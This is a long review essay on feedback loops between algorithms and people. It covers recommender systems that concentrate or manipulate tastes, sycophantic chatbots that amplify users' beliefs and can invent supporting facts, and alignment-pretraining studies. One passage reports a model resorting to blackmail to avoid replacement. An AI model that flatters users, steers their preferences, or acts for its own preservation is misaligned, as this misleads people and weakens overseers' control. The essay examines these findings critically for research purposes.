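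Barlacchi and colleagues (2026) simulated eight recommendation algorithms using data from 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm. On the Amazon data, full adoption more than doubled the overlap between customers with three of the algorithms (SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2), likely because these three recommended so little of the catalogue. In tests before the simulation, each recommended 2% to 7% of the items across all customers, while the other five each recommended 39% to 71%. On the Last.fm data, which covered many more items, overlap never rose by more than about 15%.

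The newer study also revised what researchers call the "diversity paradox", in which each person's purchases become more varied while purchases overall become less varied. The 2025 study had compared adoption rates at the end of the two years. For the newer study, the researchers followed each simulation month by month and found that individual purchases became less varied over time at every adoption rate. Customers who relied more on recommendations started with more variety and then lost it at a similar pace. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the gain in individual variety is an illusion.

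That conclusion seems too strong. The adoption rates they tested include zero, so variety also fell among simulated customers who never followed a recommendation. Those customers chose from a pool made up of 40% bestsellers and 40% items they had bought before, which encourages repetition even without a recommender. The Gini coefficient is also an odd measure of one person's variety, because it covers only items that the person has bought. Someone who buys only two items, five times each, therefore scores as more even than someone who buys ten items but has one favourite.

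The month-by-month results do show that concentration has a limit. Total sales became more concentrated as the loop continued, but more and more slowly, like film A's plays in the table.

### What happened on Netflix

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 8.5 million Netflix subscribers. For 60 days in early 2025, one group kept the recommendation system Netflix had at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during that time, such as new ways of weighting plays and ratings in the training data.

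The improvements made viewing less concentrated. Recommendations and plays shifted away from the most popular 5% of titles, mostly toward moderately popular ones, while the share of the least popular half hardly changed. The researchers measured concentration as the sum of the titles' squared shares, which is 1 if everyone watches the same title and 0.1 if ten titles have equal shares. It fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays. Subscribers also played 1.2% more distinct titles each and watched for 0.37% longer.

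Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which the system recommends popular titles when it can't predict what a viewer would like best. For example, if a viewer's favourite would be a moderately popular Danish thriller, a weak algorithm may not be able to predict this from the available data, and recommends a hit instead. A better algorithm can find the match with the same data. Moderately popular titles gain the most, because titles that hardly anyone has watched still have too little data, and hits already reach the people who want them.

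All the researchers worked for Netflix at the time, but Netflix did not design any of the improvements to favour more popular or less popular titles. A more important limitation is that the experiment compared two versions of a good recommender. The slightly better version spread viewing more widely, but the experiment does not show how either version compares with having no recommendations.

Earlier experiments on other platforms had different results. Barlacchi and colleagues cite one at an online retailer that matched their 2025 simulation: individuals' purchases became more varied, while overall sales became more concentrated. An experiment on Spotify, published in 2020, found nearly the reverse. Aridor and colleagues report that personalised recommendations spread total listening over more items, and Barlacchi and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that the recommendations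 made individual listening less varied. Recommendation therefore seems unlikely to have one general effect on variety.

Researchers have also audited platforms by recording what they recommend. *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society* (Trilling, 2024) cites studies from 2020 and 2021 that found that YouTube recommended increasingly extreme content. One of them found no similar loop on Reddit or the social network Gab. Platforms change their algorithms often, so these audits may not describe YouTube today.

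### Why simulated loops are stronger

The effects on Netflix were about 1%, while some simulated customers became twice as similar. The difference comes partly from what researchers assume about people.

Tang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *When Algorithms Mirror Minds*, provide an extreme case, since they prove that narrowing is inevitable in their model. Simulated users tend to like items that match their interests. Liking an item increases a user's interest in its category, and disliking it reduces that interest. In the simplest version, where each item belongs to one category, every round multiplies a user's interest in a category by

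1 + *ηβ* × (the category's share of all items)

Here *η* is the speed at which interests change and *β* is the strength of the bias toward what users already like. If *ηβ* is 0.1, and dramas are 60% of the catalogue and comedies 40%, interest in dramas grows by 6% a round and interest in comedies by 4%. A user who starts by liking both equally will like dramas almost seven times as much as comedies after 100 rounds. Other users who like both will drift in the same direction, so their tastes become more alike.

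In this version, nothing moves an interest back toward its starting point. The formula also omits the degree of personalisation, so interests would narrow in the same way if the recommendations were random. The result follows from the assumptions about users and is weak evidence of what recommenders do to real people.

Trilling gives three reasons why loops on real platforms seldom run to extremes. People get bored with recommendations that are too similar and go elsewhere, which makes the loop balancing rather than reinforcing. Articles and videos on a subject also have diminishing effects, so the first changes a person's mind more than the fiftieth. And people have influences outside the loop, such as friends, other media and editorial policies. Trilling accepts that there have been disastrous exceptions, and mentions research that links social media to the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar,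 but argues that such exceptions aren't evidence of how loops usually behave.

The Amazon simulations also leave out people's ability to turn recommendations down. When simulated customers follow the list, the algorithm's scores, not their tastes, determine which item they buy. On Netflix, about 80% of viewing comes from recommendations, which matches one of the highest adoption rates in the simulations. But viewers still choose among many titles on their home page and can search for something else. This may be why the concentration of plays fell much less than the concentration of recommendations.

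Experiments may also understate the effects of a feedback loop. The Netflix experiment lasted two months, while the simulations covered two years. Netflix's recommendations had also influenced viewing for two decades, so any resulting habits were present in both groups of subscribers. Recommendation as a whole could therefore have a large effect even if the difference between two algorithms is small.

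### When a system gains by changing what people like

In all of these examples except Tang and colleagues' model, people could have kept the same tastes. A recommender can also perform better by changing users' tastes, just as a forecaster can reduce its error by steering people toward predictable outcomes.

Suppose a viewer clicks on 50% of the cooking videos she sees and 30% of the celebrity gossip, but once a service has shown her gossip on ten visits, she clicks on 80% of it from then on. A system that maximises the chance of the next click always shows her cooking and gets about 50 clicks in 100 visits. A system that maximises total clicks over the 100 visits shows her gossip instead. It gets about 3 clicks from the first ten visits and 72 from the other ninety, for a total of 75, and the extra 25 clicks come entirely from changing what she likes.

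A recommendation system has a stronger incentive to change users' tastes when training rewards long-run engagement, because it then gets credit for later clicks that the change makes possible. When training rewards only the next click, showing gossip to a user who is not yet likely to click on it counts as a mistake.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied whether optimising only one step ahead reliably prevents a system from learning to change users' tastes. They call an incentive "hidden" if a behaviour would improve a system's performance but training does not lead the system to learn it. The incentive to change tastes is hidden when a system optimises only for the next click. They found that an apparently harmless change in the training method can lead the system to learn the behaviour.

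In the simplest test, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict on the next round, so the program loses a little accuracy now and gains more later. Programs with ordinary training almost never learned to do this.

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth and slightly varies their settings. Many of these programs did learn the trick, especially in large populations. Some copies make high predictions by chance and so face an easier task later. The selection step favours them because it compares scores after the task has become easier. A company selects in the same way when it runs several recommenders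 and keeps the one that gets the most engagement.

The incentive can also affect a program's behavior without selection. In another test, a program played a game in which one move scored better immediately and the other improved the score on the next round. With one standard learning method, set to consider only the immediate score, the program still chose the move with the delayed benefit 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It rarely changed its move, so when it made that move, it had usually made the same move the round before. The earlier move had raised the current score, but the program credited the improvement to the current move.

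Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service. Showing an article always increased a reader's interest in that topic, and readers who disliked the top article used the service less. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed faster and further. In most runs, almost all the remaining readers eventually belonged to a single type. A service like this can appear to predict its readers' interests better partly because the readers it predicted badly have left.

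The researchers tried to remove the incentive by moving each program to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that any change a program made benefited another program instead. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news service.

### Estimating and penalising changes in taste

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that before companies launch a recommender, they predict how it would change people's tastes. They call such a change a preference shift.

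To make the prediction, the researchers train a neural network on records of what past users saw and chose. The network estimates a user's tastes at each step. Nobody can observe tastes directly, so the researchers add an assumption about how tastes produce choices and check the network against users' actual choices. They can then let a new recommender pick items for a simulated user, have the network predict the choice, and add that choice to the user's history. Repeating this for many steps gives an estimate of how the new recommender would change the user's tastes.

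Carroll and colleagues list a few "safe shifts" in a user's tastes and treat any large departure from them as suspect, rather than trying to define which changes are bad. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial tastes. Another is the change that would occur if the user saw randomly chosen items, which they use to approximate having no recommender.

They measure the departure by asking how much a user with the safe tastes would have liked the items the real user chose. Suppose the gossip fan now gets a lot of value from her videos, but would have got almost none with her original tastes. The large gap suggests that the recommender may be manipulative. In training, the penalised system maximises the sum of three scores: the items' value according to the user's current tastes, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed from random items.

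Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true tastes they knew. The table gives the average scores per user.

| System | Judged by current tastes | By initial tastes | By tastes after random items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next choice only, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
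| Long-run engagement, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

(Totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.)

Without a penalty, the system that maximised long-run engagement scored highest by users' current tastes, but users with their original tastes would have got nothing from the same items. The system had moved nearly everyone toward one set of tastes that made their choices easier to predict. The system that optimised only for the next choice pushed users the same way, but less strongly.

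The penalty kept users much closer to their original tastes, but it lowered total engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. The total was predictably higher without the penalty, since the system was then trained to maximise it. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but a company would probably consider a 30% drop large.

The method also worked when the researchers trained and judged the systems with the neural network's estimates instead of the true tastes, as a company would have to. The estimates correctly ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one. But they gave the unpenalised system a total of 7.17 when its true total was 3.36, so a company relying on them would have underestimated the harm.

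These results all come from a simulation that the researchers designed to reward manipulation. The simulated users deliberately moved toward tastes that were easier to satisfy, an assumption from an economic theory. The simulation left out people's beliefs about the world, which also affect their tastes. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet measured how much such undesirable influence occurs in practice.

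### Which changes people would welcome

Penalising a recommender for changing people's tastes also penalises good changes. If a recommender introduces someone to jazz and they come to love it, their new favourites score badly when judged by their old tastes. Carroll and colleagues agree that a system should not try to keep people's tastes fixed, and they accept that their method will penalise some harmless recommenders.

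Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that telling good changes in users' tastes from bad ones requires knowing what users want their tastes to be, which is called their meta-preferences. A person may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, as with a guilty pleasure. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because so many dishes contain them. He would welcome a recommender that gradually got him to like mushrooms, while one that prevented the change would leave him with a dislike he doesn't want.

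People also have views about how their tastes should change. Someone may be glad to develop a taste for opera by taking a course but resent a company for secretly producing the same taste. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could warn users about the likely effect of a recommendation, as film ratings warn viewers about violence, and ask for consent. It could also tell users what it has inferred about them. A user who watched three 1970s musicals with a visiting aunt could then explain that musicals are not a new interest.

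This seems a better standard than randomly chosen items. Random items also influence people, and hardly anyone would choose them as a guide to their own development. But this standard does not replace Carroll and colleagues' method, because a system can't request users' consent to a change it can't predict. People also may not know what they want to like until they have tried it.

Ashton and Franklin themselves raise a more serious problem, which is that a recommender could change people's meta-preferences, and users would then approve of their new tastes. They argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary tastes, since walking past a fast-food restaurant may make someone want a burger but won't stop them from wanting to be healthy. How easily a recommender could change meta-preferences over several years is an open question.

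Krueger and colleagues take a different approach that doesn't require deciding which changes are good. They distinguish between removing a system's incentive to change people and giving it an incentive to keep them the same. They often prefer removing the incentive, because people should remain free to change their minds for good reasons. The jazz fan's change in taste would then incur no penalty. But a system with no incentive to change tastes can still change them by accident.

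### Have tastes actually moved?

In the Netflix experiment, people chose different titles when the recommendations changed. This is not evidence that their tastes changed, and Aridor and colleagues' model explains the results assuming fixed tastes. To show a change in taste, researchers would need to find that people still choose differently from the same options after the recommendations return to normal.

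*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on a large short-video platform. The platform wanted people to watch less late at night, so it recorded videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. For one week, it ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random group of users. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

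Luo and colleagues think that many of these users already liked celebrity videos but had seldom seen them, because the system underestimated their interest. The campaign acted as unplanned exploration. Users watched the reminders, and the system learned from this and kept recommending related videos after the campaign ended. This is unusually good evidence of the full feedback loop on a real platform, in which recommendations affect behaviour and that behaviour affects new recommendations.

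The campaign is weaker evidence about whether tastes changed. People would have watched more, and the system would have learned to show them more celebrity videos, whether the campaign created a new taste or met existing demand. Luo and colleagues argue for existing demand partly because the effects differed between users who had previously seen many celebrity videos and those who had seen few. But the recommendations did not go back to normal after the campaign, so we can't tell from the lasting increase in use alone whether the users had changed or only their feeds had.

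There is some evidence that recommendations can change what people say they like. Carroll and colleagues cite a 2013 study of anchoring in people's responses to recommendations. However, a rating that moves toward a displayed number may not reflect a lasting change in taste. The evidence that recommenders change choices is much stronger than the evidence that they change tastes, mainly because few experiments have separated the two.

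Even if Luo and colleagues are right that the campaign only revealed what people already liked, the result might not be good for those people. Someone may enjoy watching celebrity videos at 3 a.m. and still wish they were asleep. The platform's system counted the extra viewing as a sign that its recommendations had improved.

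## Language models and the beliefs people hold

A recommendation system shows people videos or articles that others have made, and viewers can usually see who made them. A language model writes the answer itself. Its opinions come from text people published and from people's ratings of earlier answers, but the answer seldom names those people. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that users see the model as an objective third party and trust a claim more when it comes from a model than when it comes from the original sources. Glickman and Sharot's participants also changed their own answers more often when they believed a conflicting answer came from an AI. If users then repeat the claim in their own writing, developers may collect it as new evidence of what people think.

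The lock-in hypothesis is that this cycle will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change. Qiu and colleagues mention the belief that the sun goes round the earth as an older example of a whole population agreeing on something false.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose 100 gardeners want to know how much a new fertiliser raises tomato yields. In each round, every gardener measures the effect in their own garden, with some random error, and tells a chatbot what they now believe and how sure they are. The chatbot combines these reports and tells everyone the result. The gardeners never talk to one another.

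In Qiu and colleagues' model, people combine beliefs correctly, except that each gardener treats the chatbot's answer as independent evidence when it already includes that gardener's own earlier reports. The gardener therefore counts the same measurements twice, reports the inflated confidence to the chatbot, and gets it back in a later answer.

Two weights determine how much confidence returns. The chatbot multiplies the confidence of each user's report by λ₁, and each user multiplies the confidence of the chatbot's answer by λ₂. A weight of 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value, and 0 means ignoring it. If *N* is the number of users plus the one chatbot, the threshold is

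(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

With 100 users, *N* is 101. If both weights are 0.11, everyone discounts what they hear by almost nine tenths. Suppose each gardener begins with one unit of confidence. The chatbot takes 0.11 from each and has 11 units. Each gardener then takes 0.11 of that, or 1.21 units, which is more than they started with, although no one has measured anything new. The gain is therefore 1.21 per full turn, and the original unit becomes 6.7 after ten turns and about 45 after twenty. With both weights at 0.09, the gain is 0.81, and the repeated evidence fades.

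When the gain is above one, the earliest measurements permanently dominate the shared belief, because each new measurement adds the same amount of confidence while the recycled confidence grows exponentially. Qiu and colleagues prove that the belief then has zero probability of converging to the truth. When the gain is below one, it converges to the truth with certainty.

In this proof, "false" covers any lasting error, however small. If the gardeners' errors are independent, the equations imply that their final estimate in this example is about as accurate as an average of well over 1,000 measurements. The danger is greater if the early measurements share a bias, or if the facts change. Measurements made after the fiftieth round would together have less than 1% of the weight, so if the manufacturer changed the formula at that point, the gardeners would hardly notice.

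The threshold may also be harder to cross than it looks. With fixed weights, a large enough population always crosses it. But Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people scale down their trust as a group grows, since a poll of five million people may sway someone less than a talk with five friends. If the chatbot averaged its users' confidence instead of adding it up, λ₁ would be 0.01 for 100 users, and the gain would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require users to trust the chatbot more than themselves. The model also omits fact-checking and anything a language model learns from sources other than its users.

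Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process using copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model. One copy played an authority that read the opinions of 100 agents and announced a summary. Other copies played the agents, who believed the authority was an expert and revised their opinions after consulting it. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. On all four, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, for example, the agents began in two camps, with an average near the middle of the scale, and ended clustered around 0.9.

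This is weak evidence about people, because the researchers told each agent how much to trust the authority. The agents also received no new evidence from outside, so they had little reason to keep disagreeing. But the result does show that agents who all consult a summary of their own views need not settle on a compromise.

### What people asked ChatGPT

To get evidence from real users, Qiu and colleagues analyzed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year, through a website other than ChatGPT's own. They extracted the concepts people mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They measured diversity mainly by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tend to be in the tree. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

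If new versions of a model learn users' beliefs and pass them back, diversity should start to fall faster when a new version arrives. The researchers looked for a sudden bend in the trend at the three version switches on the website that the data allowed them to test. On the main measure, the trend bent downward each time. For one of the GPT-3.5 switches, though, some other measures showed no clear change, and one pointed upward. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users, adjusting for date, language and other differences. All six measures of diversity fell after version changes, but only two falls were statistically significant.

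The trends over the whole period also differ, with diversity in moral, political and religious concepts falling among people using GPT-4 and rising among people using GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues suggest that users may have been finding more uses for the models, which would work against lock-in. People may also have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, though the researchers doubt this explains the difference on moral and political subjects.

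A change in the trend on the date users switch to a new model version is better evidence than a gradual trend, because most other influences change gradually. But the new version may also be better at certain tasks or refuse different requests, and either could change what people ask without any feedback from their beliefs. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain what caused the drops. A more basic problem is that the data show which subjects people raised, not their views on them. Two users who ask about abortion count as similar even if they hold opposite views, so this kind of diversity could fall without anyone changing their mind.

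### An AI that averages a society's beliefs

People also learn from one another, which the gardeners could not do. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the DeGroot model, a standard model of social learning. Each person begins with one piece of evidence about some quantity, then repeatedly replaces their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of the people they listen to. Eventually everyone agrees. The best possible result is the plain average of the original evidence, and the learning gap is the distance between that average and what people end up believing.

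The gap arises because some people's evidence gets too much weight. Suppose a majority group is twice as large as a minority, and people are ten times as likely to be linked to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. The majority has 67% of the evidence but 78% of the weight in the final belief, because its members hear each other's views so often.

Acemoglu and colleagues add an AI that learns from everyone's beliefs and reports a single answer to all of them:

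new answer = *ρ* × old answer + (1 − *ρ*) × weighted average of current beliefs

The AI updates slowly when *ρ* is close to 1. People combine its answer with what they hear from others, and the groups may give that answer different weights.

Suppose the AI weights the two groups by their true size. In each round, one group gives the AI's answers 50% weight and the other gives them 5%. The table applies the paper's formula to a fast AI, which takes 90% of each new answer from current beliefs, and a slow one, which takes 1%.

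| Group that relies more on the AI | Majority's weight in the final belief, fast AI | Majority's weight, slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Minority | 83% | 68% |
| Majority | 59% | 66% |

The ideal is 67%, and people reach 78% without any AI. When the minority relies on the fast AI, its members soon abandon their own evidence, and the AI then has little to learn from except the majority's views. The result is worse than having no AI. The fast AI helps somewhat when the majority relies on it more, although it overcorrects. The slow AI comes close to the ideal in both cases, because its first answer used the evidence people had before they influenced one another, and it keeps most of that answer.

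The paper's main theorem generalises this. A designer seldom knows exactly how divided a society is or which groups will rely on the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if updating is faster than a certain threshold, practically no choice of training weights improves learning across the whole range of societies they consider, although some choices do if it is slower.

Slow updating does no harm in this model because all the evidence arrives at the start. A real system that hardly updated would soon be out of date, so the theorem supports preserving evidence from before the AI's influence more strongly than it supports retraining rarely.

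Giving the minority extra weight isn't a reliable fix either. When both groups rely on the AI equally, and only a little, favouring the minority helps at moderate levels of segregation. In a well-mixed society it overcorrects, and in a very divided one the groups talk too little to correct the AI's bias. Favouring the majority heavily, which in the example would mean giving it more than 80% of the training weight, is always harmful.

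Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global AI with several local ones. For example, farmers might have first-hand evidence about soil, and nurses about hospital wards. Each local AI learns about one subject from the group that knows it, and that group relies on the AI more than the other group does. The researchers prove that people then learn more about both subjects than they would without AI. If a global AI replaces the local ones, learning gets worse on at least one subject, because giving farmers' evidence more weight on soil also gives it more weight on hospital wards.

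That comparison is somewhat unfair to the global system, which has to use the same weights for every subject, whereas a large language model could learn to rely on medical sources for medical questions. The local systems also start with correct information about who the experts are. The result is useful because it shows why the local systems do better. Their training data stay close to people with first-hand evidence, and mistakes about one subject do not spread to another.

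### Agreement within a conversation

A much faster cycle can occur between one person and a chatbot. The user expresses a suspicion, the chatbot supports it, the user states it more strongly, and the growing conversation history makes further support more likely. The chatbot's parameters do not change during the conversation, so this is a feedback loop only in the broader sense that includes a fixed model with changing inputs.

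*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) calls this process bidirectional belief amplification. (A *folie à deux* is a psychiatric condition in which two people share and reinforce the same delusion.) The paper attributes the chatbot's part to training on human ratings. People tend to prefer information that supports what they already believe, which psychologists call confirmation bias, so raters give higher scores to answers that agree with them. Training on those scores makes chatbots sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with users and flatter them. The same bias makes users less likely to question the chatbot's answers.

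Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations about a worrying event at work, with one copy of GPT-4o-mini playing the user and another the chatbot. Paranoia in either copy's messages increased paranoia in the other's. Because the user was simulated and the researchers had instructed the two copies to adopt different degrees of suspicion, this mainly shows that the chatbot adapts to a paranoid user. Two of the researchers are clinicians who report seeing similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis and mania, but they accept that such cases cannot establish cause.

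Even a careful thinker can be misled this way. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who updates beliefs perfectly by the rules of probability but assumes the chatbot is impartial. The user starts out 50% sure of a claim, such as that a vaccine is dangerous. Each supporting fact is one and a half times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so one fact raises the user's confidence to 60%. Once the user has seen twelve more supporting facts than opposing ones, that confidence is above 99%.

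In each round, the user states an opinion and the chatbot mentions one of two facts. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks whatever best supports the user's opinion and makes something up if necessary. When the chatbot is always sycophantic, half of the simulated users become at least 99% sure of the false claim within 100 rounds. Even when only a tenth of the replies are sycophantic, such errors are significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

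Preventing the chatbot from making things up reduces the problem without removing it. In the simulation, any given fact has a 40% chance of supporting a false opinion. An impartial chatbot supports the false opinion at that rate, but one that can choose between two true facts can do so 64% of the time. Warning users also helps only partly. Chandra and colleagues found that a user who knows the chatbot may be sycophantic, and tries to infer how much, can still end up nearly certain of something false.

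### Experiments on flattering answers

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a similar idea on 557 people with a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, that all three numbers are even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". If a chatbot then offers 8, 10, 12, that example fits both the guess and the real rule, so the user becomes more confident in the guess but learns nothing about whether it is right.

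After three rounds, 5.9% of people using a chatbot with no special instructions about its examples had found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who got examples from a random list. People using the ordinary chatbot still became more confident. People using a chatbot instructed to praise them did slightly better than those using the ordinary one, at 11.8%, which suggests that the choice of examples mattered more than the friendly tone.

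In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 3,285 people on political conversations with chatbots. Short chats with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. One-sided facts changed the attitudes, and validation made the chats enjoyable. Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased.

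*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 11 models, AI endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The study also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask who was at fault. When the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time.

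Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read one reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People who got sycophantic replies felt more in the right than those who got replies that did not flatter them, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. Whether participants thought the reply came from an AI or a person made no significant difference, but the effects were stronger among those who thought the adviser was objective.

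In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, participants also rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. If developers train on such ratings, the next version will flatter more, so these conversations also feed the slower loop through training data.

These experiments compare one kind of chatbot with another, so they do not show whether people would be better off without AI advice. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group that had no chatbot. The 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to an AI.

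The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who made predictions beforehand, 82.3% expected people to move further apart. A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but did not drive them apart compared with having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the information that comes with it. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people slightly more accurate.

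This is the strongest evidence against the idea that agreeable chatbots generally push people to extremes. It fits the political experiments better than it first appears, because Conlon and Schwardmann note that Rathje and colleagues found no effect from standard models, and found effects only from some models instructed to flatter or disagree. It is less reassuring about lock-in, because a chatbot that draws people on both sides toward the same answer also makes their choices more alike, which is an improvement only if the answer is good.

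It is also uncertain whether users' ratings will keep making chatbots more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and a comparison of 102 other models showed no rise in sycophancy over time. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four sets of instructions for one model. In a benchmark test, the model agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time with no special instructions, 54.8% with "objective" instructions and 89.5% with the most sycophantic ones. In discussions and writing tasks with about 400 people, users rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but did not rate the sycophantic versions above the ordinary one. The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions.

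Ratings may therefore have made chatbots about as flattering as most users want, and may now keep developers from reducing the flattery. These experiments were too short to test the worst cases. Participants exchanged a few messages, while the people in reports of chatbot-related delusions often talked to a chatbot for days or weeks.

### What people write about AI

People's beliefs about AI also enter the training data. If novels, news stories and research papers mostly describe AI systems that deceive people and seize power, a language model may learn that AI assistants behave this way. The prediction could then come true because developers trained the model on it, whereas Merton's bank failed because depositors acted on a false rumour.

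Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters each from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, about 1% of the training text was documents written by other language models, and the rest was ordinary text. One model's added documents described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, while the other's described AI systems considering a harmful action and choosing a better one.

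The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios, each with two possible actions. The misaligned action, meaning the one the AI's developers and users would not want, always offered the AI some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown. The researchers had written the added documents about the same situations as the article-based questions, but had written none for the textbook-based questions.

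| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions from articles | Misaligned choices, questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40% to 6% is the most convincing result, because the model had not been trained on documents about those questions. The evidence that gloomy writing makes models worse is weaker. A model that picked at random would score 50%, so neither 45% nor 51% shows much of a preference. The documents about misaligned AI also had no effect on the textbook questions. Removing discussion of AI lowered the scores, but the filter took out neutral writing about AI as well as stories of evil machines.

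Before releasing a model, companies train it further on example conversations and comparisons of good and bad answers. After Tice and colleagues gave their models this training and instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time. The model whose training had included documents about aligned AI chose it 9% of the time. The model trained with documents about misaligned AI now also chose it less often than the one trained on ordinary text, so a simple self-fulfilling prophecy does not describe all their results. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make it easier for later training to correct.

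Adding the documents only in the last 1% of the basic training worked nearly as well as including them throughout. After the later training, the rates of misaligned choices were 15.2% and 13.2% respectively, both measured without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. Adding the documents lowered average scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well through a long task. The added documents were also much more concentrated than anything people would write by chance. The experiment covers only half of the feedback loop, since nobody measured whether the models' behaviour changed what people wrote about AI.

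Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, believes the effect has occurred in a commercial system. In a 2025 test, its Claude Opus 4 model resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), the company now attributes this mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. *Teaching Claude why* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that training on stories about admirable AI systems, and on documents about the principles the company wants Claude to follow, reduced such behaviour. Training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas reduced it to zero in the company's tests. Because this very different training also worked, the success of the stories does not prove that earlier stories caused the problem.

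The benefits may also be fragile. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) tested the effects of adding such documents late in the basic training of several newer models. The documents could improve behaviour under favourable conditions, but the improvement carried over inconsistently to situations not demonstrated in training, and a small amount of later conflicting data could override it. Most of the tests used a single simple setting and one training run per condition.

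## Training on AI output and the supply of human knowledge

Tice and colleagues added documents written by language models to their training text, but these made up only about 1% of it. The share of AI-written text could become much larger by accident, because developers collect training data from the web, where AI systems now produce a growing part of what people publish. If each model learns mostly from the output of earlier models, successive models can lose variety and accuracy, a problem called model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues in Nature in 2024, made the problem widely known.

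### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

Collapse can occur without a neural network. Suppose heights in a country follow a bell curve with an average of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, so the variance (the standard deviation squared) is 100. A researcher measures 100 people and fits a bell curve to the results. A second researcher draws 100 random heights from that curve instead of measuring people, and fits a new curve to them. A third draws from the second curve, and so on.

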